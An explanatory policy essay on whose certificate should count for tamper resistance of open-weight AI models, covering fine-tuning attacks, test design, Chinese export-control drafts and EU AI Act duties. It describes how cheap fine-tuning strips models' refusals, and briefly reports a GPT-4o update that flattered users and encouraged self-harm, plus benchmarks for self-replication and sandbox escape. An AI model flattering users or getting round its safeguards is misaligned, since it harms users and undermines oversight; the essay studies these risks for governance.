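# Which country's certificate should count for AI model weights that anyone can download

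## Why downloadable weights have no obvious certifier

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, Mistral in France, and Meta and OpenAI in the United States have all published such models. Developers usually train them to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the parameters can train the refusals away. Some proposals would therefore make the release of the most capable models depend on outside testing. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that a developer should open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be mitigated. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes antitrust relief for American laboratories that publish capable models on a regular schedule, each after it passes independent risk evaluations.

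A stricter version of the idea would require a certificate, which is a formal statement by a body other than the developer (the certifier) that a named model passed a stated test. The test would measure tamper resistance, the degree to which a model's safeguards survive fine-tuning or other changes to its parameters. No state appears to require such a certificate today, and no body appears to issue one. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the decision to release rests on the developer's judgement alone. Even if certificates existed, it would be unclear whose should count and why another state should accept it, because a model published in one country can be used in all of them and no government has authority over every place where the files end up.

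### Weights, fine-tuning and copies

A language model works by doing arithmetic on a very large set of numbers called weights. To train the model, the developer has it predict pieces of text and uses software to measure each error and shift the weights slightly to reduce it. After a great many repetitions, the finished weights are stored as a set of files. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), while copying the files costs almost nothing. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, which is why specialists prefer the term "open-weight" to "open source".

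Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A hospital might use it to improve a model's medical notes. Fine-tuning on dangerous questions paired with helpful answers teaches the model to stop refusing. Separate filters that screen a model's prompts and replies give even less protection, because whoever runs the model can leave them out.

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that resist removal by fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reported a method that held after hundreds of fine-tuning steps, each a single round of adjustment to the weights. Later papers often reported resistance to thousands of training examples or more. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and found that the best result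 to withstand other researchers' attacks was only several hundred steps. They add that even an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They think that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is to make removing them onerous.

This matters for certification because a release cannot be reversed. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it runs on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published in August 2025, which Casper and colleagues found had over 3 million downloads a month from one site. That site could delist the model, which would stop many casual users, but a determined person could still find a copy stored or posted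 elsewhere. If a certifier withdrew its certificate a year after release, the model's legal standing would change, but existing copies would remain available.

### The path of one release

DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model that ended up in a Japanese national project, shows how weights can spread across borders. The comments below on legal power are inferences from where each company or person is located. They describe whom a state could reach if it chose to legislate, and most don't correspond to any existing duty.

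The developer, DeepSeek, and its staff are in China, so China is the state best placed to stop the release before publication. Its government is considering roughly this kind of power. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that a draft from the Ministry of Commerce would ban the export of AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure and might restrict the overseas deployment of "world-leading" language models.

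DeepSeek then uploads the files to a model hub, a site that stores and distributes weights. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a count of open-model downloads, treats Hugging Face as the primary destination for such models. Hugging Face is an American company, so at this point the United States acquires power over someone in the chain. ModelScope, the hub that Alibaba runs, answers to China. (Whether hubs make good points of control is a question for a later section.)

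Within hours of release, other people can mirror the weights by posting them on another site or sharing them directly. Legal power over a mirror lies with the state where its operator or servers are located, which could be any state. Licence restrictions on use also do not reliably survive when someone re-uploads a model, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a document by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI.

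Once a model's weights are released, other people make compressed copies. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, so people who want to run such a model on modest hardware have a strong reason to store each number less precisely. The person who compresses it may be a hobbyist in any country, and only that person's state and the hosting site's state have obvious authority over the upload. Compression also changes the weights, so the file people run may differ from the one a certifier tested. Casper and colleagues list compression among the alterations that can impair a model's safety.

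Others can also fine-tune, merge or otherwise change published weights to make new models, called derivatives. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, then the largest model in Japan and partly funded by a government programme. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Japan has power over Rakuten, but China's power over DeepSeek does not extend to what Rakuten publishes. Such cases are common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traces family trees many generations long. European Union rules already partly address derivatives. By Tse and colleagues' summary, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its legal "provider" once the changes significantly alter the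 model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

Cloud hosts run the weights for paying customers. Any company with servers can do this, and the Manhattan Institute names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks among the firms able to offer Chinese models. Up to three states may have a claim: those where the host is incorporated, where its data centre stands and where the customer lives.

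The weights end up on a user's private machine. The user's state has power over the user, but neither that state nor the developer can readily see what the model is doing. Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike who found that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. The governments of those countries had victims to protect but may have had no legal authority over anyone who had trained, hosted or run the model.

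### What a certificate would claim

A certificate of tamper resistance needs a precise content, or two certifiers could use the same word for different findings. A natural form is this:

For every attack *a* in the set *A* that costs no more than *B*: h(a(θ)) ≤ τ

The figures in this example are invented. Let θ (theta) be one particular chat model, identified by the exact contents of its files. *A* is the set of attacks that the certificate covers, here three recipes for fine-tuning on harmful questions and answers, which cost $50, $2,000 and $40,000 to carry out. If *a* is one of these recipes, a(θ) is the model it produces. The harm score *h* is a measurement of that model, such as the share of 200 dangerous requests that it answers usefully. Suppose the three attacked models score 0.04, 0.08 and 0.70. The threshold τ (tau) is the highest score the certifier will tolerate, here 0.10. The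 attack budget *B* is the computing power, data and skill that testers may use, simplified here to $10,000. The claim is then true, because the two attacks within budget leave the score under 0.10. With a budget of $50,000, the claim would be false for the same files, because the third attack produces a score of 0.70.

Published tests already have most of these parts. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had specially hardened. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result, scored from 0 to 1. They excluded any attacked model that had lost more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, since a model too damaged to be useful is poor evidence of real danger. Every model's harm score exceeded 0.74 under at least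 one attack, so a certifier with a threshold of 0.2, or even 0.7, would have had to refuse them all. The models were small, with up to 8 billion parameters, and researchers had already published the attacks.

The choice of *h* can reverse a verdict. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned it as a well-funded attacker might, assuming a budget of "7 figures USD in GPU hours". Refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, but the altered model stayed below OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and cyber capability. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group endorsed that finding, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025). So gpt-oss failed badly if *h* measures willingness to answer, but passed if *h* measures how much dangerous skill an attacker can get out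 of the model. Two governments could in good faith reach opposite conclusions from the same experiments. The exercise was also not a certificate in the sense used here, because OpenAI was judging its own model.

*B* is even harder to set, because the attacker chooses a budget after the certifier has finished. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six defences by running an ordinary fine-tuning attack for three full passes through its data. In all 72 runs, the defended model ended more harmful than it began. The damage varied, and one defence kept harm low on one model throughout, but most of the defences only delayed the harm. Not every attacker needs the full budget, since Tse and colleagues note that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for ordinary users to download. The relevant budget is therefore that of the most capable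 group anywhere in the world that is willing to share its work, and a certifier that sets *B* by the attackers in its own country will set it too low.

Testing cannot prove the claim. One affordable attack from *A* that pushes the score above τ refutes it, but failed attacks only lend it support, because a realistic *A* contains every combination of dataset, learning rate, training length and method, and testers can try only a finite number of them. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive and say that nobody yet has a general understanding of which attacks a tester can safely skip. Earlier work that Zloczower and colleagues describe overturned the published conclusions about two defences by changing details such as the random seed or the training software. Two competent laboratories might therefore disagree about the same model, which matters for any scheme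 in which one country relies on another's result.

A mathematical proof could in principle cover a whole family of attacks at once. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) defines such a certificate as a guaranteed minimum number of fine-tuning updates before an attacker reaches a chosen level of success. It separates a guarantee against one specified attack from a guarantee that holds for every attack in a stated family. Evidence that the developer had removed the dangerous information, for example by filtering it out of the training data, would not by itself establish the claim in the formula. The paper constructs a model that retains none of the information in question, by the standard statistical measure, and still recovers the harmful behaviour in a single update. Filtering may well help in practice,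 and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits it with far more resistance than defences added after training.

### Four questions inside one

"Whose certificate counts?" combines four questions that can have different answers for the same model. Suppose a Chinese certifier had certified DeepSeek V3 before its release, and Rakuten then wanted to build on the model.

The power to permit a release is power over the developer before the upload, and little of it remains once the files are public. Japan would have no general duty to treat the Chinese certificate as evidence of anything unless it had agreed to do so or its own law said so. Each country's government normally decides what use is lawful there, so Japan could forbid a certified model or allow an uncertified one. No law settles whom users believe. A bank might trust a private laboratory over its own regulator, or ignore certificates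 altogether, and a customer who did not know that Rakuten AI 3.0 contained DeepSeek V3 would have had no reason to look for a certificate of the original.

Five answers to the larger question recur, and each gives priority to a different part of it:

- The home state, which has legal power over the developer and its staff, should certify the model before the developer publishes it.
- Each market state, meaning a state in which people download, offer or use the model, should certify it for its own territory.
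- Governments should leave publication alone and place duties on the hubs, cloud hosts and users who handle the weights afterwards.
- States should agree on mutual recognition, so that each accepts the others' test results or certificates without repeating the test.
- An international body should set one standard for all certifiers, or issue the certificates itself.

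## The view that the developer's home state should certify

The main argument for letting the developer's home state certify is that it can act before a model's files are uploaded. It can forbid the upload and punish anyone who goes ahead, but no government can recall every copy afterward. If China had required a test of DeepSeek V3 and the model had failed, the files would have stayed on DeepSeek's servers and Rakuten could not have built on them. Japan could have acted only once the files were available to everyone, including people beyond the reach of Japanese law.

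A certifier also needs things that only the developer has. To attack a model before release, testers need its weights, and they can work faster if they know which data the developer filtered out and how it trained the safeguards. The home state can order the company to hand these over. A company that earns money in other states may well agree to their requests too, but one that only gives its weights away there has less to lose by refusing. There are also far fewer companies to supervise before a release than people who may host, alter or run the weights afterwards.

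A home state can keep power over a company that moves abroad. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, describes how Manus, a Chinese start-up that made AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks), had moved to Singapore before Meta signed a deal to buy it in December 2025. A Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. The case suggests that "home" can be ambiguous, since Singapore had a claim on Manus too. Training abroad can add to the ambiguity. Chinese companies have long rented computing power in foreign data centres to train their models, according to the law firm AnJie Broad's *The Scope and Limits of BIS Restrictions on Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). A certification law would have to specify whether registration, ownership, staff or place of training decides which state is the home state.

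Neither China nor the United States appears to use its power over developers to certify tamper resistance. But both have adopted or drafted related controls, which suggest how a home-state certificate might work and why other states might doubt it.

### China's filing system for public services

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, already runs a filing system for generative AI. *Bringing Foreign Companies' Large Models to China* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, explains who has to use it. The rules apply to anyone who offers the public in China a service that generates text, images, audio or video, even if the model runs on a server abroad. A company that provides its own model must file it with the regulator, but a company whose product only sends requests to a model that someone else has filed can use a simpler local procedure.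 In November 2025, Mercedes-Benz's Chinese sales company completed a filing for a voice assistant that relies on a ByteDance model. Siemens filed a model of its own the next month.

The duties that come with a public service mostly concern the content it shows users. The provider is legally responsible as a producer of online content and, if it handles personal information, as a processor of that information. Someone who downloads the weights and fine-tunes them at home isn't using that service, so a filing is poor evidence of how the altered model would behave.

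The system also has a gap for open weights. The rules exclude companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. On that wording, a Chinese developer that only posted weights on Hugging Face would not seem to need a filing, although it would need one for a public chatbot built on the same model. In this respect China is acting as a market state, because the filing duty depends on where the users are and also applies to foreign companies.

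### The draft export licence

On 16 October 2026, China moved closer to controlling the weights themselves. In Announcement 48, the Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Exporters need a licence for restricted technologies.

The entry most relevant to open-weight models is a restricted one. It covers a large model's weights, source code and architecture, along with techniques for training and running it efficiently. The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and ChinaTalk both set out the three conditions, any one of which is enough:

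- The developer trained the model with at least 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that a computer performs.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters.
- The model has "global leading" capability, which means a place in the world's top ten on public evaluations. These can measure overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety, training efficiency or other qualities.

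The compute condition currently covers no models. ChinaTalk cites the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. The size condition covers four models: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. It will probably cover more, since Alibaba announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026).

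These two conditions give different results because many Chinese models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network works on each token (a word or piece of a word). A common rule of thumb for the compute needed in training is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

*C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters active for each token, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has, according to its name, 2.4 trillion parameters in total and 95 billion active at a time. With *N* at 95 billion, Alibaba would need about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. If all 2.4 trillion parameters were active for every token, about 7 trillion tokens would be enough. A count of total parameters therefore catches large models that a compute threshold misses. But ChinaTalk warns that developers, who choose how many parameters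 to use, could design models to fall just below a parameter threshold.

The top-ten condition is the broadest, and it is the hardest to predict because the draft doesn't name a ranking body and rankings often disagree. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, gives an example in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that makes models run more efficiently. DeepInfer supports a DeepSeek model that ranked first for usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. If officials accept that ranking, DeepInfer could count as restricted technology even though it is not a model.

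Some of the prohibited entries come closer to a safety test. One covers AI that generates malicious code, evades detection and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Colville adds that the benchmarks include self-replication and escaping from sandboxes, the sealed environments in which people run untrusted software. These measure dangerous capabilities, and another state might well want the results. But the results alone would not show whether an outsider could restore an ability that the developer had suppressed through training.

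### How the draft treats public weights and hosted models

In CCTV News's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Export Catalogue* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce's spokesperson said of the draft that the main consideration is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The same model can therefore fall inside or outside the controls, depending on how people abroad use it. The table sets out the main cases, and its last column is an inference from how each arrangement works.

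| How a restricted model reaches people abroad | Treatment in the draft | Could outsiders fine-tune it freely? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes new weights | Licence needed, granted automatically | Yes |
| The weights are already public | No control | Yes |
| The model runs on a foreign company's servers | Licence needed | Yes, if the company receives the files |
| The model runs on the developer's own cloud abroad | Licence needed, possibly automatic | No |
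| Users reach it through an app, a website or an API (an interface for sending requests to a hosted model) | No control | No |
| A lightweight version runs on the user's device | No control | Possibly |

The exemption for public weights makes sense because an export licence can do little about files that anyone can already download. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, points out that the draft does not by itself oblige foreign companies to stop using Chinese models they have already installed. But the draft gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. The exemption for API access also makes sense for safety, since the developer keeps the weights and can change its safeguards or cut off a user.

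The treatment of devices is harder to defend on safety grounds. Colville thinks the phrase may refer to compressed models on laptops or on servers sold with the model installed. If so, weights could leave China without a licence and end up on machines whose owners can alter them. A certifier concerned with tamper resistance would have to treat those copies much like a public download.

The most important part of the draft for open releases is automatic licensing. The ministry wants exporters who publish restricted AI technology to be cleared almost as soon as they report it. Colville notes that China has no established procedure for automatically licensing technology exports, and that automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. He concludes that the priority seems to be monitoring releases rather than obstructing them, but thinks the ministries would gain a way to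 delay or block releases later.

### What is in force

The licence is a proposal, but the announcement also introduced a registration duty that took effect the same day and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *Revising the Technology Export Catalogue* (2026) stresses that registration is not a licence and doesn't mean that China has formally restricted the technology.

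An exporter must register before transferring ownership of a listed technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad or letting control of it pass to a foreign owner. The law firm gives the licensing of model weights as an example. The Ministry of Commerce can add cases, and exports already under way on 16 October also count. Exporters decide for themselves whether they must register.

The ministry mainly collects information about the exporter and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value of the deal. These questions suit a sale to a known buyer better than a public upload, which has no single recipient and usually no price. ChinaTalk reports that the form also includes a question about exports without a contract, which may be aimed at open releases. The main items do not include a test of the model's safeguards.

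The first reported clearances came within a week. On 22 October a social media account linked to China Central Television posted that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed registration and "the procedures for open-sourcing and authorising overseas use" (The Business Times, *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says*, 2026). The headline's word "approval" may be too strong, since only registration was in force and the post did not explain what the other procedures involved. The speed and the kind of information collected suggest an administrative check. The report is not good evidence that anyone tried to remove the models' safeguards.

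The consultation on the licence closed on 15 November. Two days later, *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a commentary in the state-run newspaper Global Times, noted that the consultation had ended and still called the revisions "proposed". No final catalogue appears to have been published by early December. It therefore seems that registration is compulsory, while the thresholds, the licence and its automatic version for open releases are still drafts.

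### American controls on weights and on hosted models

In January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion rule, the US Commerce Department created an export control category for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The category excluded published weights. ChinaTalk reports that the department rescinded the rule in May 2025. According to AnJie Broad, a rule of 16 November 2026 that mainly concerns remote access to advanced chips also revokes the diffusion arrangements, so the formal repeal may have come only then.

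Because of the exclusion, the rule could not have served as a certification system for open-weight models. It covered private files that a developer might send to a particular foreign recipient, whom officials could investigate, but it no longer applied once the developer released the files to everyone. Under the Chinese draft, by contrast, developers would need a licence to publish new weights above the thresholds, even if officials granted it automatically.

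The American government used its power over a developer in another way on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to restrict access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Shivam reports. A Chinese trade bulletin, the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Centre's *Weekly Report on Trade Measures and Legal Services* (2026), described the order as a ban on foreign entities using the models. By 6 July the centre was reporting that the department had withdrawn the order.

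Such an order is workable because people use the two models through a service. Each request goes to a computer that Anthropic or a partner controls, so the company can refuse requests from a given country or customer and restore access when the government lifts the order. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, the same order could have stopped it from uploading new versions or helping foreign customers, but people abroad would have kept running the copies they had. The episode supports the argument that a home state must act before an open release. It isn't an example of certification, though, because a government that can withdraw access later doesn't need to settle every question about safeguards beforehand.

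### Whether an export licence can stand in for a safety certificate

The main objection to relying on powers like these is that their criteria don't measure the risk from tampering. None of the three conditions for large models in the Chinese draft refers to attacks, an attack budget or the harm that an altered model could do. The models whose safeguards Hossain and colleagues defeated in TamperBench all had far fewer than two trillion parameters. A size threshold makes some sense because most small models are less dangerous to begin with, but it does not distinguish a model with durable safeguards from one without.

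Under the top-ten condition, a developer might need a licence because it improved its model's safety score, since safety performance is one of the rankings that can bring a model under control. Rankings also change. The same files could need a licence in March but not in September, after ten newer models had overtaken them, even though fine-tuning would remove their safeguards just as easily. The ministry says it will take outdated technologies off the list. That is sensible if the aim is to protect a technical lead, but an old model can still help someone write malicious code.

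Chinese officials do give safety reasons for the draft. The ministry's spokesperson cited the danger that non-state actors or malicious entities could obtain AI technology capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and said that AI should remain under human control. These reasons fit the ban on malicious-code technology well, but they fit the licence for large models less well, which ChinaTalk classes as mainly a protection of intellectual property. The distinction between safety and intellectual property may matter less in Beijing than elsewhere, since Xi Jinping has described protecting intellectual property as a matter of national security.

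Another state also has reason to worry that the certifier will favour its own country's companies. Suppose, using invented figures, that a release would bring its home state benefits worth 20 and lead to misuse that does 100 worth of harm worldwide, 10 of it at home. The home state would gain 10 overall and could approve the release, while other countries suffered harm of 90. Those countries might also benefit from the free model, possibly by more than 90, but the home state has no obligation to weigh their benefits against the harm to them. China has a clear interest in spreading its models. Colville calls open-source AI a key part of the leadership's strategy, and the ministry promises easier exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, an international body that China promotes.

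A home state can also be biased towards too much control. In April 2025 China announced export controls on rare earths, and according to Colville, slow licensing then crippled international supply. A country that depended on Chinese open-weight models might suspect China of refusing a certificate as a bargaining move. The American order of June 2026 gives foreign customers a similar reason for doubt, because they lost their right to use a product through a decision in Washington that they had no part in.

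Supporters of home-state certification can reply that these are faults in the licence's current requirements, and that the law could require a different test. The Chinese draft would restrict models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could harm national security or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe an exemption with four conditions: such data makes up no more than 0.1% of the total, the developer has taken security measures, the data has not substantially improved research capacity in core technologies, and the model does not reproduce the data in its output. Checking the last condition requires examining what the model does. A ministry that can make an exemption depend on a model's behaviour could do the same with a licence, and could require that the behaviour survive fine-tuning.

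It would also have to change several other things. Automatic clearance leaves no time for testing, so the most capable models would need a waiting period between application and upload. Exporters could no longer decide alone whether the rules apply to them. The certifier would need the exact files that the developer planned to publish, and any later change to them would require a new test. In the United States, Congress or the Commerce Department would need a legal basis for reviewing decisions to publish, which the 2025 rule deliberately did not cover. These changes seem possible for a state that wants them, and no other state could act as early.

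The harder problem is that a foreign government would see only the certifier's decision. If China certified a new Qwen model, Japan could not tell whether the safeguards had withstood a serious attack or whether officials had approved the model because they wanted it to spread. The certifier could reduce that doubt by publishing its attack methods, budget and resulting harm scores, with the most dangerous details removed. Once the weights were public, Japanese testers could repeat the attacks and compare the results. If they found that the home state had certified a model with weak safeguards, other governments would trust its next certificate less, but the model would already be in circulation.

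## The view that the state where a model is used should certify

Governments routinely set conditions on imported products. A foreign carmaker that wants to sell in Europe must meet European safety rules, whatever its own government has approved. Supporters of certification by the state where a model is used would apply the same principle to AI models. A country whose residents are exposed to a model's risks could decide which tests the model must pass there, wherever the developer is based.

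A home state has no obligation to count harm that its models do abroad. Certification by the state where a model is used would address this weakness, because that state has good reason to count harm to its own residents. Most countries also have no leading developer to supervise. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers jurisdictions in this position, including the European Union, and observes that each has to govern models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". If only the home state's certificate counted, these jurisdictions would have no say over the models their residents use.

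Open weights also make it easier for a market state to test a model. To test a closed model, a regulator needs the developer's cooperation, but anyone can download an open-weight model and attack its safeguards. The EU's Joint Research Centre is already evaluating Chinese open-weight models on its own secure computers without negotiating special access with their developers, according to LB.ua's *Cybersecurity Researchers in Europe Test Chinese AI Models* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. The drawback, as with Japan and DeepSeek V3, is that such testing normally starts only after release.

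The EU has gone furthest in regulating foreign developers who give their weights away, so its AI Act is the best guide to how certification by the state where a model is used might work.

### How a free download comes under the AI Act

In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission, the EU's executive, explains how it interprets the relevant parts of the Act. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

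Suppose Alibaba uploads a new Qwen model to Hugging Face for anyone to download. Whether the EU AI Act applies depends on a series of definitions, starting with that of a general-purpose model, which is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts any model that took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text, so a modern chatbot model easily qualifies.

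Alibaba must also have placed the model on the Union market. Under the Act, this means making it available there for the first time, and "making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. Nobody has to pay, so a free download can count. The guidelines give the example of a model first uploaded to a public hub for direct download on the Union market. A hobbyist's upload might not be a commercial activity, but an upload by a company that publishes models to build its business probably is.

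The duties fall on the provider, the person or organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. If a developer uploads a model to a repository that someone else runs, the Commission treats the developer as the provider. Alibaba, rather than Hugging Face, would therefore be responsible for the Qwen model. The Act applies to providers wherever they are established, so it covers Alibaba even though the company is in China.

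A provider outside the EU must normally appoint an authorised representative inside it before releasing the model. Article 54 of the Act allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to address the representative as well as the provider or instead of it. A representative who has reason to think the provider is breaching its obligations must end the arrangement and immediately tell the AI Office why.

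### Why the open-source exemption ends at systemic risk

The Act exempts many developers of open-weight models from appointing a representative and from preparing technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. These developers must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. A licence would not qualify if it were limited to research or required a separate agreement once a product passed a certain number of users. The developer may include proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety.

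The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which are those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can designate others.

The reasons for the exemption explain its limits. The guidelines justify it by saying that open models benefit research and the economy, and that publishing the weights and other information provides transparency. But publication does not show whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and if the model could, the developer can no longer withdraw it. Publication can justify skipping some paperwork, but it is a poor reason to skip an assessment of danger.

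The provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will do so, which may be before training is complete. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. (The last duty loses much of its point for an open-weight model, since nobody needs to steal files that the developer gives away.)

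A provider can argue that its model does not belong in the category despite the compute used to train it, but the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason. Even an excellent certificate of tamper resistance would therefore not restore the open-source exemption. The provider could use the certificate only as evidence that it was reducing the risk.

### When a developer excludes the EU

A developer might try to avoid these duties by keeping its model out of Europe. Suppose a Chinese developer releases a model outside the EU, and a company in Singapore builds it into a tutoring app that it sells in Spain. Under section 3.1 of the guidelines, the Commission considers the model to have entered the EU market when the app does. The Chinese developer is then the model's provider, even though it never dealt with a European customer.

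The Singapore company becomes the provider of the model as well as the app if the developer has excluded "in a clear and unequivocal way" the distribution and use of its model in the EU, including its use in systems meant for the EU. *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, interprets the rule the same way.

This keeps someone responsible, but that person may find it hard to comply. If the model has systemic risk, the Singapore company would have to document and evaluate a model that it did not train, perhaps without knowing what data the developer used. If the model is less capable, the company might still not benefit from the exemption, because a licence that forbids use in the EU would probably not count as open source under the guidelines.

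The rule covers only companies that build a model into an AI system. The guidelines do not explain what happens when a person in Spain downloads the weights alone from a hub despite the licence, or posts a copy for others. If the developer left the download open to European visitors, the Commission could argue that the developer had made the model available in Europe, whatever the licence said. The developer could reply that the licence forbade that use, and a court might have to decide.

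### People who alter the weights

Someone who significantly alters a model can also become its provider, but the Commission's threshold is high. The indicative test in its guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute than the one-third threshold. For a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, that threshold is about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose an attacker fine-tunes the model on 1,000 harmful examples of 1,000 tokens each, with 100 billion parameters active per token. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, this would take about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, roughly a ten-millionth of the threshold. The attacker could publish a version that answers dangerous questions without becoming a provider under the compute test.

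The Commission could still argue that such a change significantly increased systemic risk, since the compute test is only indicative. The guidelines justify the threshold partly on the ground that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how modifications of that size would change the risk. This suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including cheap fine-tuning that removes refusals, and account for them in its own assessment. On that reading, the Act already gives developers of the most capable open-weight models a reason to test tamper resistance.

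### An evaluation duty without a certificate

None of this amounts to a certificate of tamper resistance. In its published answers to common questions, the European Commission says the provider performs the required evaluation, using standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, with documented adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). The AI Office can question the results and run its own tests. But the Act does not require an outside body to find, before release, that the safeguards survived a stated set of attacks within a stated budget.

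It is less clear whether a provider must use outside testers at all. In November 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to have external experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But Schwab and colleagues conclude that the EU does not require third-party involvement, and the Commission's own list of duties does not mention outside testers.

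Part of the difference may lie in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can follow to show they comply with the Act. According to the guidelines, external evaluation is still developing, and evaluators may at first use inconsistent methods. The Commission plans to take this into account when it enforces the Act, and the AI Office may develop a common approach.

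Schwab and colleagues note that the Code binds only the developers that sign it, and that a recent amendment removed the Commission's power to extend a code to everyone. A developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the law, such as by comparing its measures with the Code's, and it can expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

A certificate needs a standard for passing, and even a strict rule on outside testing would not supply one. Schwab and colleagues found that most official instruments that call for AI testing do not specify a threshold, a benchmark or what would count as failure. A developer could hire an independent laboratory, receive a long report on how the model's safeguards broke, and still have no way of knowing whether the model had passed.

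### What the Commission has done with its powers

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require a provider to reduce risks and order a model's recall. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025, including the DeepSeek release that drew worldwide attention that January, have until August 2027 to comply.

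The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and monitoring of models after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

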